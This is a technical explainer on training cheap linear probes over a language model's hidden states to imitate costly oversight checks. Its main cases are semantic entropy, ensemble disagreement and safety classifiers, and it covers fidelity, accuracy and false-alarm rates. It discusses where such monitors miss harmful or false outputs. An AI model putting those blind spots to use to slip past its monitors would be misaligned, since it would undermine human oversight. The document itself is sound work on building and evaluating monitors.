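# Distilling expensive oversight checks into cheap monitors on a model's internal states

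## Expensive checks, activation probes and distillation

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers who release one to the public want to catch problems such as false answers and dangerous instructions. Several of the better methods require running the same model a few more times or running another model beside it. An *expensive check* is an oversight procedure that needs extra model runs for every output it evaluates.

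Those runs take money and time, but a developer can save most of both by training a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the expensive check's verdicts. The developer first runs the check offline on a large set of examples and records the verdicts. The probe then learns to predict them from the monitored model's activations, which are numbers the model already computes as it writes. Training a small system to imitate a larger one is called *distillation*, and here the expensive check is the teacher and the probe is the student. Once trained, the probe can predict a verdict with very little extra computation.

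### What the expensive checks cost

One check asks the model the same question several times. If the answer to "What is the capital of France?" is Paris every time, it is probably sound; if the answers are Naples, Rome and Berlin, they are probably invented. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and puts the usual number of extra answers at five to ten per question. Another model then has to sort the answers by meaning, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The resulting score, called semantic entropy, measures how spread out the answers are over distinct meanings. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors of false answers, timed detectors on 100 cases each. Those that need repeated answers consistently took longer than those that, like probes, reuse the signals from a single answer.

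An ensemble is a group of separately trained models that all process the same input. The average of their outputs tends to be more accurate than any single member's output, and disagreement among them is a warning sign. But every member must be trained, stored and run on each input. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, warned that these demands can rule out ensembles for a service with many users.

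In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge, human or machine, picks the winner. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a possible approach to questions whose answers a human expert cannot evaluate directly. Each debater speaks once per round, so two debaters and three rounds take six runs, plus one for the judge. The transcript the model has to read also grows with each speech.

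A separate classifier or judge is a second model that reads the exchange and returns a verdict. It adds only one run per exchange, but that run uses a large model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that a monitor about as capable as the monitored model could double the cost. Anthropic's first safety classifiers of this kind increased computation by 23 percent, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The computation also grows with the number of things to look for. A judge whose question comes before the text must reread the whole text for each new question, as Tillman and Mossing (2025) point out in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. If the question comes after the text, the judge can read the text once and process only the last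 few tokens separately for each question.

### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model is a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, which the next layer takes as input. This list is the token's *hidden state*, or *activation*, at that layer. It contains information computed so far that later layers may use, and some of that information is also useful to a monitor.

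A linear probe is about the simplest classifier one can put on top of a hidden state $h$:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a learned weight from $w$, sums the products, adds a constant $b$, and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a given state lies. The probe does no reasoning about the text, so it can detect a property only if the model's own computation has already represented it along some direction.

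The formula gives one score per token, so the developer also has to decide how to combine several hundred scores into one. An average over all tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long text, while a maximum can flag a text because of one odd word. Cunningham and colleagues use a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens and lets the probe stop a response while the model is still writing it.

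They also estimate how much computation a probe needs, using Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They assume it has 46 layers with hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A probe on all the layers at once then has about 188,000 weights, and each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter, or about 8 billion per token, which is some 21,000 times as many. Even if the layer count were off by a factor of two, the probe's computation would be negligible compared with that of generating the token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a ratio of about a million to one between medium-sized language models and a probe on a single layer.

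These ratios apply only when the hidden states are already available. The company that runs the model has access to them, but a customer who receives only text usually does not. Some probes also read the hidden states of a different model from the one that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) measures such a detector. Its "observer" model must first process the text, which takes 60 to 198 milliseconds per case on an A100 graphics processor. Repeated sampling takes seconds, so the saving is still large, but the added processing time is no longer close to zero. The same is true of "prompted probing", which Tillman and Mossing recommend where computing power allows. The model receives the text again with a question about it, and the probe reads the hidden states that follow.

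### The recipe

The order of work is much the same whichever check supplies the verdicts.

1. Collect inputs that resemble the traffic the probe will meet. A distilled probe needs no answer key at this stage. Kossen and colleagues took their questions from quiz data sets for convenience, and note that any unlabelled set of suitable inputs would have done.
2. Run the expensive check on every input, offline, where a few seconds or a few dozen model runs per case do no harm.
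3. Run the monitored model once on each case and store its hidden states next to the verdicts. Somebody has to choose the layer and the token. Kossen and colleagues tried every layer and two positions, the last token of the question and the last token of the answer; Kramár and colleagues settled on one layer from the middle of the model. Storage can become the bottleneck. With inputs of up to a million tokens, the stored states no longer fitted into the memory of Google's accelerators, and training cost 22 times as much as on short inputs.
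4. Fit the weights so that the probe's output comes close to the verdict.
5. Choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm, using cases that played no part in the fitting.
6. Deploy the probe. When the score passes the threshold, the system can refuse, log the case, or hand it to a more expensive monitor.

The usual measure of closeness in step 4 is the cross-entropy loss. For a verdict $q$ and a probe output $p$ it is

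$$-\left[\, q \log p + (1 - q) \log (1 - p) \,\right]$$

and it is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. If the check only returns yes or no, $q$ is 1 or 0. If it returns a probability, $q$ can be that probability, a *soft label*, and the probe then learns that one case was a near thing and another was plain. Soft labels sound strictly better because they contain more information. In practice Kossen and colleagues converted their scores into high and low before training and found that this compared well with soft labelling.

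Step 5 requires judging which mistakes are worst. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks, weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They weighted a false alarm on a harmless computer security question less than half as heavily as a miss, because they considered an occasional refusal there tolerable. Their findings informed probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of its Gemini model.

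### Three sources of labels

Many probes that do the same job as an expensive check were not trained on that check's verdicts, which is easy to forget when comparing results.

A *distilled probe*, in the strict sense, is trained on labels produced by the expensive check. The probes of Kossen and colleagues qualify because their labels are semantic entropy scores. So does the probe that Cunningham and colleagues trained on the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4, with soft labels from a large safety classifier. This method is convenient because nobody has to know the right answer and the check can label as much text as the budget allows, but the check's mistakes also go into the labels.

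A probe can instead learn from ground truth when someone knows the right answer. Tillman and Mossing used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for violence, harassment and similar content, and they used an answer key for factual questions. Kramár and colleagues used short attack prompts labelled by cybersecurity specialists. Such labels are slow to collect, and for some questions no one has them.

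To create labelled synthetic data, a developer instructs a language model to write some texts that have the property and some that lack it, and uses the instruction as the label. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write messages from high-stakes and low-stakes situations. When they asked for examples directly, the model relied on words that gave away the label, so they generated the situations first and then the messages. They also removed texts that a word-counting classifier could sort by a few words such as "minor" or "trivial".

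These sources overlap. McKenzie and colleagues then had GPT-4o score the stakes of each synthetic text and discarded the ambiguous ones. They acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's notion of high stakes rather than a broader one. Tillman and Mossing's probe learned from an answer key indirectly, through a language model that marked the answers.

How much the source of a probe's training labels matters seems to depend on the task. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that soft labels from the large classifier and yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data led to similar performance. Someone building such a system could therefore use either, but the probe's success is little evidence for distillation itself, because the probe would have worked about as well without the teacher. By contrast, Kossen and colleagues found that on kinds of questions absent from training,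 their distilled probes caught false answers better than probes trained on correctness.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A distilled probe can fail in two ways, and one number cannot show both. *Fidelity* is how closely the probe reproduces the verdicts of the expensive check. *Accuracy* is how often a verdict matches the truth, whatever the check would have said. Take an output that really is harmful:

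| Expensive check | Probe | Faithful to the check? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags it (right) | Flags it | Yes | Yes |
| Lets it pass (wrong) | Lets it pass | Yes | No |
| Flags it (right) | Lets it pass | No | No |
| Lets it pass (wrong) | Flags it | No | Yes |

A probe often agrees with a wrong check where the check has a systematic blind spot. For example, a model that learned a popular falsehood in training will repeat it in all ten samples, so the consistency check will pass it, and so will a perfectly faithful probe. The case in the last row of the table also occurs in practice, because a simple student sometimes does not reproduce its teacher's erratic mistakes.

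Fidelity limits how far a probe's accuracy can differ from the check's. Suppose the check is right on 90 percent of cases and the probe matches it on 95 percent. The probe's accuracy can then range from 85 percent, if every mismatch falls on a case the check got right, to 95 percent, if every mismatch falls on one of the check's errors. So a probe with high fidelity cannot be much less accurate than the check on the same cases, but fidelity alone does not determine where in that range its accuracy falls.

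The distinction between fidelity and accuracy comes from *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), which uses "generalization" for what this definition calls accuracy. They trained image classifiers to imitate other image classifiers. When teacher and student were networks of the same size and design, more training data brought the student closer to the teacher but made it less accurate. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, fidelity and accuracy rose together, though the student still fell well short of matching the teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports something similar for language models, where agreement with the teacher had only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation with the student's performance. These students were whole networks, so the results are only a caution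 for linear probes.

Stanton and colleagues also show why raw agreement is an unreliable measure of what a student has learned from its teacher. Suppose three models, trained independently, are right 55, 75 and 95 percent of the time. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60 percent of cases, while the middle one must agree with the strongest on at least 70 percent, because some agreement comes simply from both models being right. They correct for this with a control: they train another student in the same way from an unrelated teacher, and see whether the real student matches its own teacher any better than the control does. For probes, the natural equivalent is to compare a distilled probe with one trained on ground truth and see which matches the check more closely.

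### AUROC and the cost of false alarms

Most papers on probes report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. It needs no threshold and does not change with the proportion of positive cases. It can measure either quantity from the table above, fidelity if the check's verdicts determine which cases are positive, or accuracy if the truth does. Kossen and colleagues compute both.

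Because AUROC does not depend on the proportion of harmful cases, it is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in deployment, where nearly all traffic is harmless. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on data sets unlike their training data. But with the threshold set so that 1 percent of low-stakes cases raised an alarm, the best probe caught only 43 percent of the high-stakes ones. The best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55 percent, so the problem is not limited to probes.

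If a monitor with that probe's error rates checked a million exchanges, a hundred of them dangerous, it would catch 43 dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 230 would be genuine. Users will not put up with that many false refusals if each alarm means a refusal. Developers therefore fix the false-positive rate first, at a very low level, and then measure how many dangerous exchanges the monitor still catches. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their comparison of probes and classifiers so that each refused 0.1 percent of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. A looser threshold makes sense only when an alarm triggers a closer look instead of a refusal.

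A monitor's *operating point* is the pair of error rates at its chosen threshold, and fidelity to the expensive check matters most there. A probe can rank a million ordinary cases in nearly the same order as the check and still differ from it on the few hundred highest-scoring cases, which are the only ones that raise alarms.

### Origins of the idea

Distillation predates activation monitoring. Its modern form goes back to Hinton and colleagues, who credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing earlier that a single small model could acquire the knowledge of a large ensemble. Hinton and colleagues added a way of training the small model, or student, on softened probabilities from the larger teacher. A network that recognises a picture of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and a student can learn something from these differences about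 how the teacher generalises. In a speech recognition test, an ensemble of ten networks raised the share of correctly classified sound frames from 58.9 to 61.1 percent, and a single distilled network reached 60.8 percent, keeping more than 80 percent of the gain with a tenth of the computation.

Christiano and colleagues applied the same idea to AI safety in 2018 with a method called iterated amplification. A human expert answers a hard question by breaking it into parts and giving these to several copies of a model. The model is then trained to predict the final answers of this slower, more expensive team, without the breakdown into parts, and copies of the improved model are used in the next round. The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding distances in a graph, and used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. They therefore showed that the training loop works but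 provided little evidence about real oversight.

The closest precursor to the distilled probe is an experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and marked them against a key. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", which amounts to a soft label of two thirds. A small extra output on the model then learned to predict this success rate from the question alone. It separated new trivia questions the model could mostly answer from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864, but this fell to 0.606 on a story-completion task it had not trained on. The method differs from a distilled probe in the strict sense because the labels depended on the answer key and the training adjusted the entire model along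 with the new output. Two years later, Kossen and colleagues used neither an answer key nor whole-model training.

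## Replacing ten sampled answers with one hidden state

Kossen and colleagues used a model's agreement with itself instead of an answer key. They asked the model each question ten times, measured how far the answers differed in meaning, and trained a linear probe to predict that measurement from the hidden state of a single answer. This is the clearest case of a distilled probe. Two of the team, Jannik Kossen and Yarin Gal, had also helped develop the check it replaces, which was described in a 2024 *Nature* paper.

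### From ten answers to one score

The check begins by sampling ten answers from the model at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely token, while at 1 it samples tokens according to the probabilities it computed. If the model can answer a question reliably, its ten answers will usually mean the same thing even at this setting, though the wording may vary.

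A second model then groups the answers by meaning, using a test called two-way entailment. Statement A entails statement B if B must be true whenever A is, and two answers belong together only if each entails the other. As replies to the question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together, but "Paris" and "a city on the Seine" don't, because the Seine runs through other cities too. The procedure compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Kossen and colleagues used DeBERTa-Large, a fairly small language model, to test entailment between answers of a few words, and GPT-3.5 for full sentences.

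Semantic entropy is the entropy of the resulting groups:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{10}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$, and the natural logarithm gives a result in nats. Suppose six answers mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Marseille. Then

$$H = 0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.3 \times 1.20 + 0.1 \times 2.30 \approx 0.90$$

The measure is 0 when all ten answers agree and reaches its maximum, 2.30, when they all differ. The original version weights each group by the probability the model assigned to its answers. Kossen and colleagues instead weighted each group by the number of answers in it. Counting works even for models whose probabilities are unavailable, and it keeps answer length from skewing the weights, since a long answer nearly always has a lower probability than a short one.

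Ten answers are a small sample, so the score is noisy. If a model gives one answer 90 percent of the time, all ten samples will agree in about 35 percent of trials, giving a score of 0, and the score will be 0.33 or more in the rest. A probe fitted on many questions can average out some of this noise, so its predictions can be less noisy than the scores it was trained on.

The score is also computed per question, so all ten answers share it. If six answers are Paris and one is Marseille, both get 0.90. A perfect copy of this check could therefore flag a question that the model answers inconsistently, but it could not pick the right answer from the ten.

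### From scores to a probe

Kossen and colleagues split the scores into high and low at the threshold $\gamma$ that makes the two groups as uniform as possible, by minimising

$$\sum_{H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j > \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{high}})^2$$

where $\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$ are the group averages. Take six questions with scores of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.8. A cut between 0.3 and 0.9 leaves a total of 0.51, and a cut between 0.9 and 1.6 leaves 0.56. The rule prefers the smaller total, so the question with 0.9 counts as high. Had the third score been 0.5 instead of 0.3, the totals would have been 0.61 and 0.59, and the same question would have counted as low. "High entropy" is thus relative to the other questions in the training set. This seems to matter little in practice, because a cruder rule that put half of the questions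 in each group worked almost as well.

The model then answers each question once more, taking the most likely token at every step, and the researchers store its hidden states. They use logistic regression, the standard method, to fit the linear probe described earlier, which predicts the high or low label from these states. The training sets contain only about 2,000 questions for short answers and 1,000 for long ones. For the main comparisons, the probe reads five neighbouring layers together. In Llama-2-7B, each layer's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 20,480 weights, about ten times the number of short-answer training questions. A penalty on large weights makes such a fit workable, but the probe can still easily learn patterns that occur only by chance in its training set.

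The experiments used general trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions people had typed into Google (NQ Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD), the last normally asked without the passage. Llama-2 in two sizes, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini gave short answers of about 15 characters. Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B gave one-sentence answers of about 100 characters.

### How closely the probe follows the full check

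On short answers, the probes separated high-entropy from low-entropy questions with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and data set. AUROC here measures fidelity. Scores generally rose towards the model's last layers, but with full-sentence answers they more often peaked in the middle layers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mainly prepare the next token, which in a sentence often has more to do with grammar than with the answer.

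Probes that read the last token of the question did only slightly worse than those that read the end of the answer. Reading the earlier position also saves compute, because the system can decline to answer, or send the question elsewhere, before generating any tokens. The success of these early probes fits the point that semantic entropy describes the question.

The highest figures call for some caution. On BioASQ, the probe for Llama-2-7B did very well even in the earliest layers, where the model has probably not worked out much about its answer. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes-no questions. Because their answers have only two possible meanings, their entropy is at most 0.69 nats, against 2.30 for an open question. The probe could therefore score well by recognising yes-no questions, which Kossen et al. think is the likely explanation. Auditors of such a probe would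 want to measure fidelity separately for each type of question.

Another experiment tested whether the probe tracks changes in the model's uncertainty. TriviaQA includes passages that contain the answers, but the other experiments left these passages out. Adding the passage raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26 to 78 percent and cut its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. (Elsewhere in the paper, this model's accuracy on TriviaQA without passages is 64.8 percent, so the 26 percent probably reflects a different prompt or scoring method.) The probe's estimated probability of high entropy clustered around 0.9 without the passage and fell clearly when it was added, although the probe's training data included no passages.

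The questions stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the probe had not just memorised which topics are hard. But a probe that reacted to the mere presence of a long passage would show the same drop, and an irrelevant passage of the same length would have been a useful control. The result is also an average over questions, so it does not show how well the probe ranks individual questions once passages are present.

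### Catching false answers

Fidelity matters only if it helps to catch false answers. The natural comparison is with a probe of the same form trained on whether the model's answer was correct. The June 2024 version of the paper seems at first to give conflicting results for tasks where the training and test questions come from the same data set. According to the text, correctness probes do better on most layers and tasks, but a table shows the two kinds performing about equally well.

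The text describes only Llama-2-7B, layer by layer, while the table averages over tasks for each model and uses the best group of layers for each kind of probe. The differences in the table range from 2.8 AUROC points in favour of the entropy probe to 2.0 points in favour of the correctness probe, and several are smaller than their standard errors. It is fair to call this a tie, which is still a good result for the entropy probe because its training used no correct answers.

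Kossen and colleagues tested the probes on unfamiliar tasks by training each one on one data set and testing it on the others. The entropy probes performed best for every model.

| Model | Answers | Lead of entropy probe over correctness probe (AUROC points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
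| Llama-2-70B | One sentence | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | One sentence | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

The lead is smaller for one-sentence answers, which are closer to what a chatbot writes. Full semantic entropy, which samples ten extra answers, still outperformed both probes on unfamiliar tasks. A developer with enough compute for those samples would still catch more false answers with the original check.

Kossen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why the entropy probe transfers better, but did not test them against each other. One is that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so its hidden states are likely to represent it, whereas correctness depends on facts outside the model and on a sometimes unreliable answer key. Consistent with this, the entropy probes predicted entropy better than the correctness probes predicted correctness. The other explanation is that correctness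 probes learn shortcuts. If a model does well on geography and badly on sport, a probe can score well by detecting the subject, but this shortcut fails on a data set with other subjects. The shortcut explanation seems quite plausible because the probes had ten times as many weights as training examples. More training data might therefore shrink the entropy probe's lead, although Kossen and colleagues expected it to improve the entropy probes as well.

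### Attempts by other groups

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), a different group at Oxford, rebuilt both the check and the probe on newer models in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions, two of them medical, and found that the value of semantic entropy depends heavily on the model. On TriviaQA, the full check caught false answers with an AUROC of 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B but only 0.752 for Gemma 3 4B. A correctness probe that read only the question scored 0.813 for Llama, 0.752 for Gemma and 0.888 for Qwen3 4B, where the full check scored 0.844. So on familiar questions a single hidden state can sometimes do better than repeated sampling, provided someone has an answer key to train the probe.

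Phillips and colleagues then used a small logistic regression to combine one entropy-based score with the correctness probe's score into a single estimate of risk. When the entropy score also came from a probe, the system needed only one pass of the language model. Averaged over the four models, the combination ranked answers better than entropy alone on all three data sets. The two scores complement each other partly because the model gives some wrong answers every time, so their entropy is zero.

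They also tested a setting closer to actual use, in which a system may decline to answer. The system gets a target error rate, say at most 15 percent of the questions it answers, and uses a calibration set to choose a threshold for declining that meets it. With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, the entropy-based methods could not meet targets that strict unless they declined nearly everything, and their error rate on new questions stayed well above the target. Adding the correctness probe brought it much closer. They trained the combining step on the same examples as the correctness probe, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is.

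The OpenHalDet benchmark of Li and colleagues reports scores for a "semantic entropy probe" on four models, with averages on question answering between 0.65 and 0.81. A summary table in the paper lists the method as using semantic-entropy labels, but the appendix describes a probe trained on labels of "correct" and "hallucination". That makes it a correctness probe, so its scores are not evidence for or against distillation.

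The benchmark is more informative about the teacher. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, its version of full semantic entropy scored 0.791, well below the 0.884 that Phillips and colleagues found for the same model and data set. Li and colleagues sampled five answers, used a different entailment model because the usual one would not run on their system, and weighted answers by their total probability instead of counting them. The two groups also graded answers differently, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Anyone distilling the check should validate the labels first, because a probe trained on a weak version of semantic entropy will learn to predict that version.

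The most negative result comes from computer code. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, trained semantic entropy probes on three small code-writing models. Because two programs can look different but do the same thing, the team grouped sampled programs by behaviour using symbolic execution, which works out what a program does for whole classes of inputs. The probe's score correlated with passing the tests at between −0.196 and −0.475, depending on the model. Higher predicted entropy went with more failures, as it should, but the relation is loose. If half the programs were correct and the scores followed bell curves, these correlations would correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.61 to 0.78.

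They then used the probe to trigger corrections. When the probe's score passed a threshold, the model wrote the program again, up to five times, until the score fell. On HumanEval, a collection of short Python tasks, this lowered the share of correct programs by 3 to 10 percentage points for all three models. Random rewriting often replaced a correct program with a wrong one. Rewriting until the program passed its tests raised the share by 6 to 26 points.

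The size of the harm is uncertain. All the reported changes on HumanEval match whole numbers of problems out of 31, which suggests a test set of that size and a loss of only one to three problems per model. Rakasi and colleagues did find losses in five of six cases when they added a second benchmark, so the existence of a loss seems more certain than its size. Their comparison also leaves out full semantic entropy, so it doesn't show whether the probe copied the check badly or the check itself is a poor guide to whether code works. These two faults call for different repairs. The one method that correlated strongly with correctness, at up to 0.842, was the share of sampled programs that passed the tests, but the same tests defined correctness, so that result is nearly circular.

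The case for distillation rests mainly on a comparison between an entropy probe and a correctness probe on tasks neither was trained on. None of these teams set out to repeat that comparison, so the evidence for the advantage in the table above still comes from the original experiments, which used models from 2023 and 2024.

### Agents and retrieved documents

Repeated sampling uses even more resources when the model is an agent, meaning it takes actions, such as searching the web, before it answers, because each sample has to repeat those actions too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, tested the distilled version on a small model, Qwen-1.5B, with questions from HotpotQA, which usually require facts from more than one source. The model wrote a search query, received titles and snippets from a web search service, and answered from them. The researchers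 collected 20 complete runs per question, grouped the final answers by meaning and computed semantic entropy as before. They then trained probes on hidden states from one run, taken after the model had read its search results.

This is a harder target than the original one. The runs can differ because the model is unsure of the answer, because it might search for something else, or because the snippets conflict. The probe's input comes from only one run, but it has to predict the spread over all of them. A linear probe and a small neural network still predicted the labels well, and did better with late layers than with early ones. HotpotQA's own ratings of easy, medium and hard were little help in predicting the spread, because the number of distinct answers overlapped heavily across the three levels.

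Shi and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when one part of an agent system passes its result to another. A clean answer carries no sign that the search behind it was a guess. They compared passing on the answer alone with adding a numerical score, a verbal description of the uncertainty, or information from the hidden states. The hidden-state version best predicted whether semantic entropy was high. Because semantic entropy was again the target, this measures the probe's fidelity to it. They did not test whether the probe would catch wrong answers from a web-searching agent, especially one that finds the same misleading page in all 20 runs.

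*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) adapts semantic entropy probes for systems that answer from retrieved documents. An existing detector, ReDeEP, estimates how much an answer draws on the documents and how much on knowledge stored in the model's weights. *SEReDeEP* replaces both estimates with changes in a probe's output, for instance from before to after a block of the network that is thought to store facts. The reported accuracy gain over ReDeEP was 3 to 10 percent. However, semantic entropy describes a set of complete answers, so it is less clear what a probe's output means at a single token in the middle of a layer.

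### Teaching the model to state the probe's confidence

A customer who receives only text cannot run any of these probes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a probe to train the model to write a confidence figure next to its answer. After training, the probe is no longer needed.

Their probe learned from whether answers were correct, so it is not strictly a distilled probe. Its training data came from 10,000 TriviaQA questions, with another language model grading the answers against a key. The probe reads the hidden state between the end of the model's written reasoning and the start of its answer. They judged it mainly by expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and the actual share of correct answers. A model that states 90 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time has an error of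 0.20. On EntityQuestions, a set of questions about people, places and works, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an error of 0.529. The probe's error was 0.014, although it had trained only on TriviaQA.

For the transfer, the model answers each training question 20 times, giving its reasoning and a stated confidence each time. The probe scores every answer, and a program replaces the stated confidence, including any mention of it in the reasoning, with the probe's score. A judge model discards texts that no longer make sense, such as one that calls an answer "definitely true" and then gives it 35 percent. The researchers then fine-tune the base version of the model, from before instruction training, on 10,000 of the remaining texts. For comparison, they train other copies on different confidence labels. The table gives the calibration error on three data sets not used in training.

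| Source of the confidence label | Qwen3-14B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.542 | 0.634 |
| Share of the model's answers that were correct | 0.227 | 0.251 |
| Share of the model's answers that agreed with this one | 0.236 | 0.169 |
| Probe's score for this answer | 0.113 | 0.140 |
| Probe's average score for the question | 0.099 | 0.089 |

The average for the question did best, probably because the probe is poor at telling a model's answers to the same question apart. Its AUROC for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones within a single question was only about 0.65. When Xi and colleagues used it to choose the best of several answers, it did about as well as a majority vote. Semantic entropy probes have this limit by design, but this probe had it even though its labels differed from answer to answer.

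Surprisingly, the share of correct answers estimated the model's true success rate on a question more closely than the probe did, but training on it gave about twice the calibration error. To find out why, the researchers built hybrid labels for Qwen. Combining the probe's ranking of the training texts with the numerical values from the share of correct answers gave an error of 0.145, while the reverse combination gave 0.233, so most of the benefit came from the probe's ranking. Their explanation is that the probe's labels differ only in ways the hidden state already represents, which the student can learn to recognise on new questions. The exact success rate also varies in ways the hidden state does not represent, and the student can only memorise these question by question.

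That resembles the argument of Kossen and colleagues that a property of the model is easier to learn than the truth. But another result from Xi and colleagues is evidence against that argument. Their correctness probe transferred well to new data sets, with an AUROC of 0.913 on EntityQuestions and 0.826 on NQ Open, whereas correctness probes had transferred badly in the earlier work. The newer probe had about five times as many training questions and could read the hidden state after some reasoning. Its new data sets were also closer to TriviaQA than biomedical questions are. Xi and colleagues did not train a semantic entropy probe for comparison, so it is still unknown whether the distilled probe would outperform a correctness probe with that much data.

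## Compressing the disagreement of an ensemble

Repeated sampling measures one model's uncertainty about its answer. An ensemble consists of several models, usually with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Training pushes them all towards the same output on inputs that resemble the training data, but not on unfamiliar inputs. There, their outputs depend on random differences in their training and tend to differ. A monitor can therefore treat disagreement as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, without needing the right answer.

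Disagreement among an ensemble's members does not reveal errors they all make. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how this shared, "invisible" error and the disagreement change with model size. The trends it fits to public model families imply that making models ten times larger reduces disagreement by 24 to 37 percent and shared error by 42 to 53 percent. As models get larger, disagreement therefore seems to account for a growing share of what they don't know, but the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest error any model could reach.

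### Ambiguity and disagreement

Some uncertainty comes from the input itself. A badly written digit may be a 1 or a 7, and every member may sensibly give each a probability of 0.5. Researchers call this *data uncertainty*, and more training does not remove it. *Knowledge uncertainty* comes from gaps in what the models have learned, and it appears as disagreement. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, separate the two with a quantity called mutual information:

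$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(\pi_m)$$

Here $\pi_m$ is the list of probabilities from member $m$ of $M$, and $H$ is entropy. The formula takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. For a question with two possible answers, it gives these values in nats:

| Probability of "yes" from the members | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
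|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| All 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The choice of disagreement measure can change which method looks best. *probly* (2026) describes a software library for such measurements, including a "zero-one" measure that is zero whenever all members favour the same class. Members agree on most inputs, both familiar and unfamiliar, so this measure barely separates the two.

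The distillation method of Hinton and colleagues trains the student on the ensemble's average. That average is 0.5 in both of the table's first two rows, so the student gets the same target for an ambiguous input as for one on which the ensemble's members disagree. Later methods try to preserve the distinction between these two cases.

### Learning the spread of predictions

Malinin and colleagues trained a student to represent the ensemble's whole set of predictions. For each class $c$, the student outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. The average probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the $\alpha_c$. The larger $\alpha_0$ is, the more tightly the predictions cluster around that average. With two classes, $\alpha = (50, 50)$ describes members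 that all predict about 0.5, and the mutual information is 0.005 nats. With $\alpha = (0.1, 0.1)$, the average is still 0.5, but most members predict close to 0 or 1, and the mutual information rises to 0.56 nats.

Training makes the members' actual predictions as likely as possible under this distribution, by minimising

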